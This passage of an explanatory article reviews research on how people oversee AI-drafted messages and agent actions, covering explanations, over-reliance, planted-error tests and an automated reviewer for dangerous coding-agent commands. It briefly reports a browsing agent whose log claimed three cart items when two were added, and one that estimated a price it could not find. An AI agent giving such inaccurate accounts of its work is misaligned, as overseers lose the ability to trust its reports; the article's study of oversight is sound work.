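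At these rates, replacing the log with the consequence display in the earlier example of a queue with 585 messages, 90 of them bad, would stop seven or eight more bad replies a day, block about eight more good ones and save almost an hour of reading. The real figures would probably differ, because half of the study's requests were unsafe and reviewers who rarely see a bad message may be less alert.

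The study was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance. Every consequence statement was correct, so the study did not test how reviewers respond to wrong ones. In real use, software would have to work out the consequences. In a separate test on 120 violations, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Even correct statements did not help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with either display, perhaps because a single statement is too short to explain how data passed from one file to another.

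### Clearer displays and false confidence

Volunteers in that study judged their own accuracy somewhat better with the consequence display than with the log. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports a less welcome effect on confidence. The paper describes three studies using the browsing agent Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

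In the first study, people gave the agent tasks and reviewed its work on the standard display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six people noticed. In the failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items added to the cart, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log.

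For the next study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand and asked people whether the agent's finished answer was correct. The summaries were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written account with citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

| Summary | Correct judgments, all answers | Correct judgments, wrong answers only | Mean time per answer |
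|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |
| Written account with citations | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Checklist | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |

Each summary came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The participants' comments also help explain it, since people who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to follow but can hide a mistake within a single step. A hold reason that lists "read the customer's email, checked the order, consulted the policy" carries the same risk, because the model may have done all three and still misread the policy.

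The final study compared an improved checklist, which linked to the full record, with the standard display. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the checklist (37 of 48) and 72.9% with the standard display (35 of 48). Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took them an average of 230 seconds with the checklist and 271 with the standard display.

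Their confidence changed more than their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, people who accepted a wrong answer rated their confidence at 3.6 with the standard display and 4.8 with the checklist. For people who accepted a correct answer, the ratings were 5.1 and 4.7. Low confidence was therefore some warning of a mistake with the standard display, but with the checklist people were about as sure when they were wrong as when they were right. The numbers are small and the intervals wide, but a company should be careful about using reviewers' confidence to choose which approvals to check again.

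The checklist's green check marks may be part of the cause. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave a requirement a check mark whenever the agent's own record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. Many products could easily have the same flaw if they show a check mark beside "policy checked" based on the drafting model's own record.

### Do explanations cause over-reliance?

These results are part of an older dispute about whether explanations reduce over-reliance, which means accepting a machine's answer when it is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied 1,626 people who judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered law school admission test questions. An AI about as accurate as the participants recommended an answer. Some people saw only the recommendation and the AI's confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted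 words or a written argument. The explanations made people more likely to accept the recommendation whether it was right or wrong. This raised their accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall they did no better than people who saw no explanation.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends on how much effort they save. If reading the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the AI's answer unchecked. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find their way out of mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made no difference to over-reliance in easy mazes. In hard mazes they reduced it, and the reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand.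 People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money. As an everyday parallel, the researchers note that people rarely send an automatically suggested reply to an important email from their boss.

The two findings are compatible. Reading an argument about a test question takes about as much effort as answering it, so Bansal and colleagues' explanations saved little effort. In the refund example, comparing "60 days" with a quoted policy of "30 days" takes a few seconds, while finding the policy could take minutes. A hold reason like this should help because, as with the explanations in the hard mazes, checking it is easier than doing the task without it. An explanation of why a reply might sound rude would save much less effort, because the reviewer still has to read the whole reply and form a view. Many judgments about messages also lack the definite answer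 that a maze has.

Later work suggests that explanations usually do not help. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* summarises a meta-analysis of more than 300 measured effects, in which neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. Such an average can mask opposite effects in different tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that the best form of help depends strongly on the task, and warns that a fluent but wrong explanation may hide an error.

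The closest of these experiments to checking messages separates evidence from the machine's opinion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant had already researched each sentence, and ten groups saw different parts of its work or none of it. The main comparison used 280 sentences for which the assistant's confidence was low and its answers were right about 60% of the time. Unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. The only display that significantly improved their accuracy, to 73.3%, showed just the search results and selected quotations from web pages.

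People who saw the quotations were more accurate than unaided people when the assistant had reached the right verdict (79.3% against 71.3%) and no less accurate when it had reached the wrong one (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with a confidence score had a similar effect when the assistant was wrong, even though the scores were fairly well calibrated. A debate display, in which the assistant argued for both possible verdicts, avoided over-reliance but gave no benefit when the assistant was right.

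*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) had earlier reported over-reliance on ChatGPT's explanations in fact-checking. Both studies support quoting the policy and the order record in a review queue rather than adding a paragraph on why the reply is probably wrong. But the advantage may not last. When Jain and colleagues repeated the test after the pool of raters had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped significantly, and the full display with verdict and confidence made people less accurate than when they worked alone. An experienced support agent who knows the refund policy by heart may gain little from seeing it quoted.

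Evidence also has to be easy to reach. In Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' *Show me the evidence* (2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or call for more research, a choice much like approving or holding a draft. Two source documents were one click away in the same window, and 64% of people opened both for every claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, people followed the links 10% to 28% of the time.

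People who saw a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those who saw none). All groups accepted wrong verdicts at similar rates, about 36% overall, so this difference did no measurable harm. People may have opened the documents mainly when an explanation looked doubtful. Some also trusted a document more because it contained statistics, even though the researchers had removed all source names. A hold reason should therefore state where a quoted figure comes from.

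Another approach is to ask the reviewer small questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 difficult items on which the AI had low confidence. Showing people the AI's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right but did not significantly raise it where the AI was wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people instead answered parts of the problem without seeing the AI's answers. A review screen could show the questions "What return period does the reply give?" and "What does the policy allow?" before the approve button appears.

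These findings apply less directly to hold reasons because, in the experiments, the explanation supported the answer that people were deciding whether to accept. A message reviewer sees two machine outputs, a draft and a hold reason that casts doubt on it. The reviewer can send a bad reply by trusting the draft too much, or block a good one by trusting the hold reason too much. The warnings about over-reliance therefore apply most directly to the drafting AI's own justification, which supports sending the message.

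### Highlighted passages and content moderators

Social media moderators' work is closer to message review, since they read text that a filter or a user has already flagged. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, recruited 25 professional moderators at Snapchat and had each judge 2,400 posts. For a third of the posts, moderators saw only the text. For another third, they also saw the policy rule the post had supposedly broken, and for the rest, they saw highlighted passages with labels such as "target" and "dehumanizing comparison".

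Showing moderators the rule did not change their speed. Showing them the labelled passages saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the usual 18 seconds. Neither changed accuracy significantly. In a survey afterwards, 80% said they had looked at the rule only when in doubt and 12% said they had ignored it, whereas 60% said they had used the labelled passages consistently. Professional moderators already know the rules. Reviewers may likewise grow used to a hold reason such as "promises a refund", but the exact words that triggered the hold differ every time.

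The researchers deliberately attached wrong explanations to 10% of the posts, and accuracy did not fall. This offers limited reassurance because those posts did break the policy, so a moderator who believed the wrong explanation would still reach the right decision. Another 10% were harmless posts presented as violations. These were a better test of misplaced trust, and accuracy did not fall there either. But 90% of the posts deserved removal, while only 15% of held replies were bad in the earlier message example. A moderator who accepts almost every flag will do well in the first setting and badly in the second.

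Explanations can improve accuracy when the violation is hard to see. In *BiasX* (2023), moderators read each post with a statement of the stereotype it implied. Statements written by experts raised accuracy by 4.7% overall and by 7.2% on toxic posts that were hard to recognise. Statements written by a model had mixed effects. In one case, the model explained an implicitly toxic post as harmless and misled people who would have done better without the explanation. Naming only the group that a post targeted could also mislead moderators, without making them faster or more accurate. The equivalent in a message queue would be a label such as "legal" with no explanation of the legal problem.

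### Judging before or after the machine

The order in which people see information can affect their judgement. An anchor is a first value that pulls later estimates towards it. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people read background information and saw a high or low number, either before or after the background, then estimated quantities. When the number came first, their estimates were on average 51% as far from it as the true value was. When it came afterwards, they were 68% as far away, so it had pulled them less. The anchors were plain numbers, so the size of the effect does not carry over to a machine's verdict, but the result is a reason to let reviewers read a message before they see why it was held.

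A stronger measure is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), in a summary of earlier research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment in which forcing people to think more, for example by delaying the AI's explanation, made them accept fewer wrong recommendations but also fewer correct ones. In a review queue, reviewers who rejected correct reasons for holding a reply would approve bad replies.

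Hiding the machine's findings altogether may be worse. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers of short AI-generated video ads in which the product had to match a shop's catalogue photographs. Automated judges flagged possible faults, and the reviewers accepted or rejected each finding. In 60 ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes. Two reviewers who saw the same ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of them reviewed the ads both ways, two weeks apart, and marked 57% with the findings and 19% without.

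The extra marks could be real faults that people miss on their own, or mistakes they copied from the judge. Agarwaal and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no independent answers for these ads. On a separate set of scenes, 46% of the product judge's flags were right, while reviewers of the ads accepted 75% of its product findings. The gap could mean that reviewers trusted the judge too much, or that more of its flags were correct on the ads, which probably contained more faults than the separate set.

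The reviewer who saw ads both with and without the findings also lost focus when the findings were missing. Without them, the share of scenes the reviewer marked as wrong fell from 25% in the first 20 ads to 12% in the last 20, and the median review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings on screen, the reviewer marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. This exploratory analysis covers only one person, but it suggests that specific findings can keep a reviewer engaged through a long session.

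A compromise is to show the reviewer the message and the relevant records first, and to reveal the hold reason only after the reviewer has made a provisional decision. The reviewer can then form an independent view and still benefit from the filter's work. This would take more time, and it would not remove anchoring completely, because a reviewer who knows that a filter fills the queue also knows that the message was flagged for a problem. Mixing in randomly sampled messages, without labelling them until after the provisional decision, would make being in the queue a weaker sign of a problem.

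### Should every hold carry a reason?

Giving a reason for a hold saves the reviewer from searching the whole message for an unknown fault, but some filters have no reason to give. A scoring model may produce 0.82 without identifying any passage, and a random sample contains messages that nothing flagged. If the screen requires an explanation anyway, the simplest solution is to have a language model write one, but the model may invent a fault. The reviewer then wastes time on it or rejects a good reply. The misleading model-written statements in *BiasX* show that a poor explanation can be worse than none.

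Missing evidence needs its own label for a similar reason. Hossain and colleagues' software reports "unknown" when its records are incomplete, instead of labeling the action safe or a violation. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies also wanted to know whether the agent had found information that contradicted a requirement or had found nothing. A reviewer might reject the refund reply if told "no exception on file" but would need to ask a manager if told "the exception records were unavailable."

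Even a correct reason can draw attention away from another fault. The headphone reply also promises that a replacement charger will arrive on Friday. Suppose the customer never ordered one. The good hold reason covers only the refund, so a reviewer may correct that sentence, think the problem is solved and approve the rest. *Trusting the Tool* calls this an error of omission, in which a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. Following the machine's incorrect advice is an error of commission.

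Highlighting can have this effect within a single paragraph. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a beer review that opens with a positive sentence but ends negatively. If the display highlights only the opening, a reader can easily stop there and misjudge the review. The video ads offer more evidence. Among scenes that more than one person reviewed, 26 of the 29 product faults that the judge had not flagged were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 it had flagged. Reviewers agreed little about unflagged faults, but this does not prove that the flags distracted anyone, since unflagged faults may simply be harder to see and some may not be real.

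Agarwaal and colleagues ask reviewers the same six questions about every ad, whether or not an automated judge has flagged anything. The questions cover the product, scene, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. Reviewers found a problem with the script in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the automated judge had passed the script. If reviewers had seen the script question only after the judge flagged the script, they would not have been asked it in those 60 reviews.

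A message queue could use a shorter list of questions about the recipient, the facts, the promises and the attachments, with the hold reason beside the question it concerns. The refund warning would then appear under "promises", and the reviewer would still have to confirm the reply's other promise, the charger. When the filter has no specific reason, the screen can show this and the reviewer can use the questions as a guide. The list adds time to every review, and reviewers may start ticking the boxes without looking. An organisation can detect this only by testing whether reviewers still catch faults that the hold reason does not mention.

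## Experiments with planted errors

An organisation can directly measure how often reviewers still catch errors by planting some in the queue. For example, someone copies an ordinary reply, changes the return period from 30 days to 60, places the copy in the queue and counts how many reviewers stop or correct it.

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting some in the queue, because they know the right answers beforehand. Ordinary logs cannot provide this measure, because the only judgment they record on a held message is that of the reviewer being tested. However, the results apply only to the kinds of error planted and the conditions in which reviewers saw them.

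### Physicians and AI-drafted replies to patients

The experiment closest to a message queue comes from primary care, where some doctors use AI to draft answers to questions patients send through online portals. In a simulated exercise, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 practising physicians 18 such questions, each with a draft to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists. One misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's illness as a stomach bug when the symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

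The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* tested 20 physicians on four planted errors. Fifteen missed the error involving ketoacidosis, and at least 13 missed each of the others. The average physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four.

Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps while improving the tone. A manager who took edits as a sign of careful review would have credited those physicians with checking the draft.

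After the experiment, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought them safe to use, although 19 of the 20 had sent at least one message containing an error. Reviewers' satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to how many errors they catch.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Reviewing 18 messages is unlikely to have tired anyone, and errors were not rare, since more than one draft in five had one. But some physicians might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft, and the experiment had no group working without drafts for comparison. The estimates are also rough with only 20 people. Five catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate from about 11% to 47%.

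### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A much larger test used commands from a coding agent instead of messages. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 professional testers whom the company hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of a routine one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did not run anything harmful. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which an automated reviewer decides in the user's place, on the same commands.

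The testers blocked 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%) and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). The automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the reverse happened in six cases. The other numbers in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
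| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If each command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated reviewer, 943 would have been blocked, only six more than the automated reviewer blocked alone. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so they were less likely to stop the commands for which a second check would have been most useful.

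These figures cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that refused everything would score 100%. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer stopped in this study.

The artificial setting could have moved the result in either direction. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and developers might read more carefully when a real database is at risk. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual.

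Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several of its plans. The company does not list the commands it tested. If they were mostly of kinds that its automated reviewer handles well, the 89% would overstate the reviewer's performance, but that would not explain why people approved 86% of them. Willison accepted that constant prompts do not keep people safe, but pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

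The 13.6% figure is a poor estimate for message queues because a permission prompt interrupts developers in the middle of other work, whereas a queue reviewer's job is to read. The physicians, whose task was to read and edit, caught about a third of the errors.

### Did the testers stop paying attention?

The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Attention may have declined as prompts accumulated, but the catch rate could have fallen even if nobody's attention did. People who approve at a glance get through more prompts than people who read them, so they could make up more of the group still working after the fiftieth prompt. Long sessions may also have involved different kinds of task.

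Anthropic does not say how it chose when to make the swap. The automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat throughout, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise. An experimenter could settle the question by giving everyone the same number of prompts and randomly choosing, for each person, whether the dangerous one comes fifth or fifty-fifth.

Even if the decline is real, it explains few of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early on, before many prompts could have tired them. Some may already have been in the habit of approving prompts, since Claude Code's users approve 97% of them in everyday work. Others may have seen no reason to protect a test environment.

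### When bad items are rare

The testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session, while the physicians saw four bad drafts in 18. Psychologists have studied the effect of such proportions by asking people to look for a target, such as a T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an early result by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one and 30% when 1% did.

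When targets are rare, people may miss more of them because they get worse at telling targets from other items or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) separated these two explanations by combining 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's threshold for reporting a target was higher by 1.8 standard deviations on average when targets were rare (95% interval about 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly.

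For a reviewer, the equivalent might be a reply that says "we'll take care of the fee". A reviewer who has stopped three improper promises that morning may ask whether the sentence waives the fee, while one who understands the policy equally well but has seen none for a week may let it pass.

People also inspect fewer objects in each picture when targets are rare, and decide sooner that the picture contains none, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making people respond more slowly and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, and they also produced more false alarms.

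The looser filter in the earlier example cut queue precision from 15% to 5%. If people respond to rare bad messages as they do to rare weapons, that change would lower the catch rate somewhat even if the company avoided rushed reading by hiring enough staff to keep a full minute for each message.

How far it would fall is uncertain. Smaller studies in Caruso and colleagues' analysis tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals published only the striking results. The effect was also larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right, and message reviewers seldom get that feedback. Finding a shape in a picture also differs from checking a promise against a policy. However, the analysis found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, so experience offers little reassurance.

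### Errors in the machine's advice

Researchers who study trust plant errors in the machine's advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, helped by a computer system set up to suggest the wrong category for some of them. The radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

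The drop from 80% overstates the harm done by wrong advice, because correct advice also helped. A reader who copied every suggestion would score 100% with correct advice and 0% with wrong advice. Measuring the harm alone would require the same readers' scores on the same images without any suggestion.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a later experiment in which nine readers rated 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans as clean 19 times out of 30 without the AI, but only seven times with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

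Experience seemed to protect readers in both experiments, but to different degrees. The false marks on the brain scans never misled very experienced readers, while very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The brain-scan study had few readers and tested only false alarms by the AI. In a message queue, the closest parallel is a mistaken hold reason that leads a reviewer to reject a good reply. The physicians faced the opposite risk, because the machine presented something bad as fine.

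Warnings and training may not be enough to stop people from following wrong AI advice. In a chest X-ray experiment described in the same review, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in which wrong advice misled physicians trained in how AI works. Sánchez also cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with weak designs, so the size and duration of the effect remain uncertain.

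People who change their minds after seeing an AI's output do not always do so out of blind trust. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked trainee radiologists why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, they said about equally often that the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason. Similarly, a hold reason can lead a reviewer to look again or simply to agree, and the log entry would be the same in both cases.

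### Telling fatigue, rarity and trust apart

All three causes lead reviewers to approve bad messages, but they need different remedies. Hiring a second reviewer halves each person's load, which should relieve fatigue. It doesn't make bad messages less rare, because each reviewer still sees the same share of them. An organisation can find out which cause matters most by planting the same errors under different conditions.

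| Cause | When reviewers should miss more | Comparison that would reveal it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Late in a shift, with recovery after a break | The same errors at the start and end of shifts, and after breaks | Shorter shifts, more reviewers |
| Rarity | After a long run of good messages, even when fresh | The same errors in queues with different shares of bad messages | A more precise filter |
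| Trust | From the first message, if the machine vouches for it | The same error with and without the machine's assurance | Source evidence, judging before seeing the machine's view |

Trust best fits the physicians' results, since the session was short and errors were common. The testers' results could involve trust, fatigue or the expectation that prompts will be harmless. Fatigue is the hardest to isolate, because people who review a long run of harmless prompts both get tired and come to expect another harmless one. The same problem applies to the video-ad reviewer who marked fewer scenes as the session went on, and it would apply to any company that measured a fatigue curve like the one Turan assumed. If the catch rate recovers after a break while the mix of messages stays the same, fatigue is the more likely cause.

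Older research on vigilance does not settle how well reviewers catch errors in held messages. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watched for signals that appeared briefly and vanished. An X-ray or a held message stays on the screen until someone decides about it. A reviewer who misses a bad reply has usually had enough time to see the fault, but either stopped reading too soon or judged the fault acceptable.

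### Planted errors as a routine test

Airports already test their baggage screeners this way every day. Software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the scans of real passengers' bags, and tells the screener at once when an image was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. Under European rules, many airports require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some police-report software also inserts deliberate errors into its drafts for officers to find.

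A company that wants to do the same with messages first has to decide how many errors to plant. Planting only a few gives a rough estimate of the share a reviewer catches, as these intervals for a reviewer who catches 80% show.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 250 | 200 | 75% to 84% |

Detecting a change in the catch rate takes more planted errors. In the earlier example, the looser filter does harm if the catch rate falls from 80% to below about 73%. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall to exactly 73%, the company would need about 570 planted errors under each filter, which would take eight weeks per filter at ten a day. Detecting a fall to 50% would take only about 40 per filter, or four days. Routine testing can therefore reveal a large drop quickly, but not a gradual one.

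These calculations treat all errors as equally hard to catch. If half of the planted errors are wrong names and half are improper promises, an overall rate of 80% could mean that reviewers catch every wrong name but only 60% of the promises. The company should report a separate rate for each type, although each rate will then be based on fewer planted errors.

Judging individual reviewers on small samples is also unfair. Suppose a reviewer whose true catch rate is always 80% sees 20 planted errors a month and has to stop at least 14. The reviewer will fail by chance in about 9% of months and has roughly a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in a year. A manager could pool several months before judging an individual, or use monthly results only for the whole team.

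### Making planted errors look real

If reviewers can recognise planted errors as tests, their detection rate measures how well they spot tests rather than real errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the planted threat images used at an airport. About 34% either had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray but only 8% for threats inside bags.

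Reviewers can also recognize a planted message by its details, such as a customer with no order history, an order number that matches no record or a writing style unlike the drafting model's. The safest starting point is probably a bad reply that the company's own AI wrote and that a reviewer or a customer later caught. The tester can change the names and dates, and build matching customer records so that a careful reviewer has something to check. A second person should confirm that the planted error is actually wrong, or reviewers will lose marks for correct decisions.

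The mix of planted errors matters as much as their appearance. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), students searched for two rare letters, T and O, while the researchers planted extra examples. Planting only one letter improved detection of that letter but not of the other. Eye tracking suggested that this happened because people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often. A company that plants only wrong refund amounts may similarly train its reviewers to check amounts while they go on missing wrong attachments, and its test scores would still rise.

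In baggage screening, a test score can be far from performance elsewhere. Screeners at the European airport scored 88%, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% for baggage screeners. These figures come from different tests, so they do not show how much the routine images inflate scores, but they are a reason not to treat the score on planted errors as the catch rate for real ones.

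Testers need to choose the hold reason as carefully as the message. If the reason always identifies the planted error, the test shows only whether reviewers believe the filter. Testers can instead show one group a reason that identifies the error, a second group a reason about a different part of the message, and a third group no reason at all. In the headphone reply, for example, the second group could see a reason about the refund, while the planted error is the charger that the customer never ordered. If the second group caught the error less often than the third, that would be direct evidence that hold reasons draw reviewers' attention away from other errors.

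### Keeping planted errors away from customers

Reviewers will approve some planted errors, so the sending system has to block them whatever the reviewer does. The company can keep a list of planted messages, hidden from reviewers, that the sending system checks before each dispatch. Giving planted messages a recipient address that the company controls adds a second barrier. Planting the error in a copy of a real draft also matters, because altering the draft itself could leave a customer without an answer.

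Besides approving a planted message, a reviewer may cause harm by passing it to a manager or starting a refund in another system. The software should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer makes a decision, and the company should keep the records behind the test out of its accounts and customer statistics.

Testing in an isolated copy of the queue avoids most of these risks. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends a separate environment for testing tools that handle patients' messages, because connecting them to live medical records too early can endanger data. Biro and colleagues' simulation had the same advantage. But reviewers in a separate environment know that nothing is at stake, so this method is better for testing a new screen design or a new type of hold reason than for checking everyday attention.

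### Can the tests themselves make reviewers better?

Planted errors might improve reviewers' detection as well as measure it, because they make bad items less rare. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planting extra letters raised detection of the more often planted letter from 70.5% to 78.9%, with no increase in false alarms. However, the task was so clear-cut that false alarms stayed below 2%, so any increase would have been hard to detect.

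*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) tested planted targets in a harder task by comparing two ways of using the same effort. In one, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements, as in an Australian breast-screening service. In the other, one person searched each image and the time saved was used for planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With planted targets, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial of the method. The method could still suit a company that would accept extra false alarms to stop a few more bad replies.

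Planting errors as often as Becker and colleagues did would take a lot of reviewers' time. They added one planted item for every three to five real ones. In a queue of 585 messages a day, that means 117 to 195 extra messages, or about two to more than three hours of reading. Ten planted messages a day would be enough for a rough measurement and take ten minutes to read. Planting errors may also slow the review of real messages. In Chen and Howe's first experiment, participants took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when targets were planted, and 13.5 seconds when they weren't. If planted errors made a message reviewer only 10% slower, the average wait with 50 messages arriving an hour would rise from 5 minutes to about 12.

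Feedback seems to work best when it covers the planted errors and little else. Caruso and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to report a target when they received feedback on every item, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Feedback on planted errors alone makes targets seem more common. Becker and colleagues recommend it especially after a miss, since a reviewer who didn't notice the error has no reason to expect another.

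The effect on trust is harder to estimate. Becker and colleagues note that baggage screeners have said planted images make the work more engaging, but reviewers who discover a secret test may conclude that their managers are trying to trap them. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets in advance, reasoning that nobody could deceive professional radiologists in a real clinic. A company can likewise announce that the queue contains planted errors without saying which messages contain them. It should also make planted errors quick to investigate, because a reviewer who has spent half an hour tracing a nonexistent customer's order will be less patient with the next real case.

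## Records of review in everyday use

An organisation that has not planted errors has to judge its reviewers from ordinary records, where the easiest figure to find is the approval rate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 messages should not go out and that reviewers never refuse a good one. A perfect reviewer approves 99.0% of the messages. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers in Anthropic's study did with dangerous commands, lets through eight or nine of them but approves 99.86% of all messages, less than one percentage point more than the perfect reviewer.

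A manager who knew that exactly 10 messages were bad could tell the two reviewers apart, since one would refuse 10 messages and the other only one or two. In practice nobody knows how many are bad, and a perfect reviewer would also approve about 99.86% if only one or two messages in 1,000 were bad. Mistaken refusals make the counts even harder to interpret, because a reviewer who refuses 30 messages may have stopped all 10 bad ones and 20 good ones, or 30 good ones and none of the bad.

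Changes in the approval rate are just as ambiguous. In the earlier example of a company with 10,000 replies a day, reviewers approved about 88% of the messages that the original filter held. If they had kept their 80% catch rate under the looser filter, they would have approved 96%, because a larger share of the queue was harmless. If their catch rate fell to 50%, as the example assumes, they would approve 98%. Most of the rise comes from the filter, and the reviewers' lapse, which causes all the harm, adds less than two percentage points.

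### What edits, time and complaints add

An edit is better evidence that someone read a draft than a click on "approve", but people edit for many reasons. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* examined notes that an AI wrote from recordings of clinic visits. Of the 960 notes with editing data, physicians left 14.9% untouched. They changed a median of 9% of the AI's words, and averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. The heaviest editors may have been the most careful, or they may have received worse drafts or preferred their own wording.

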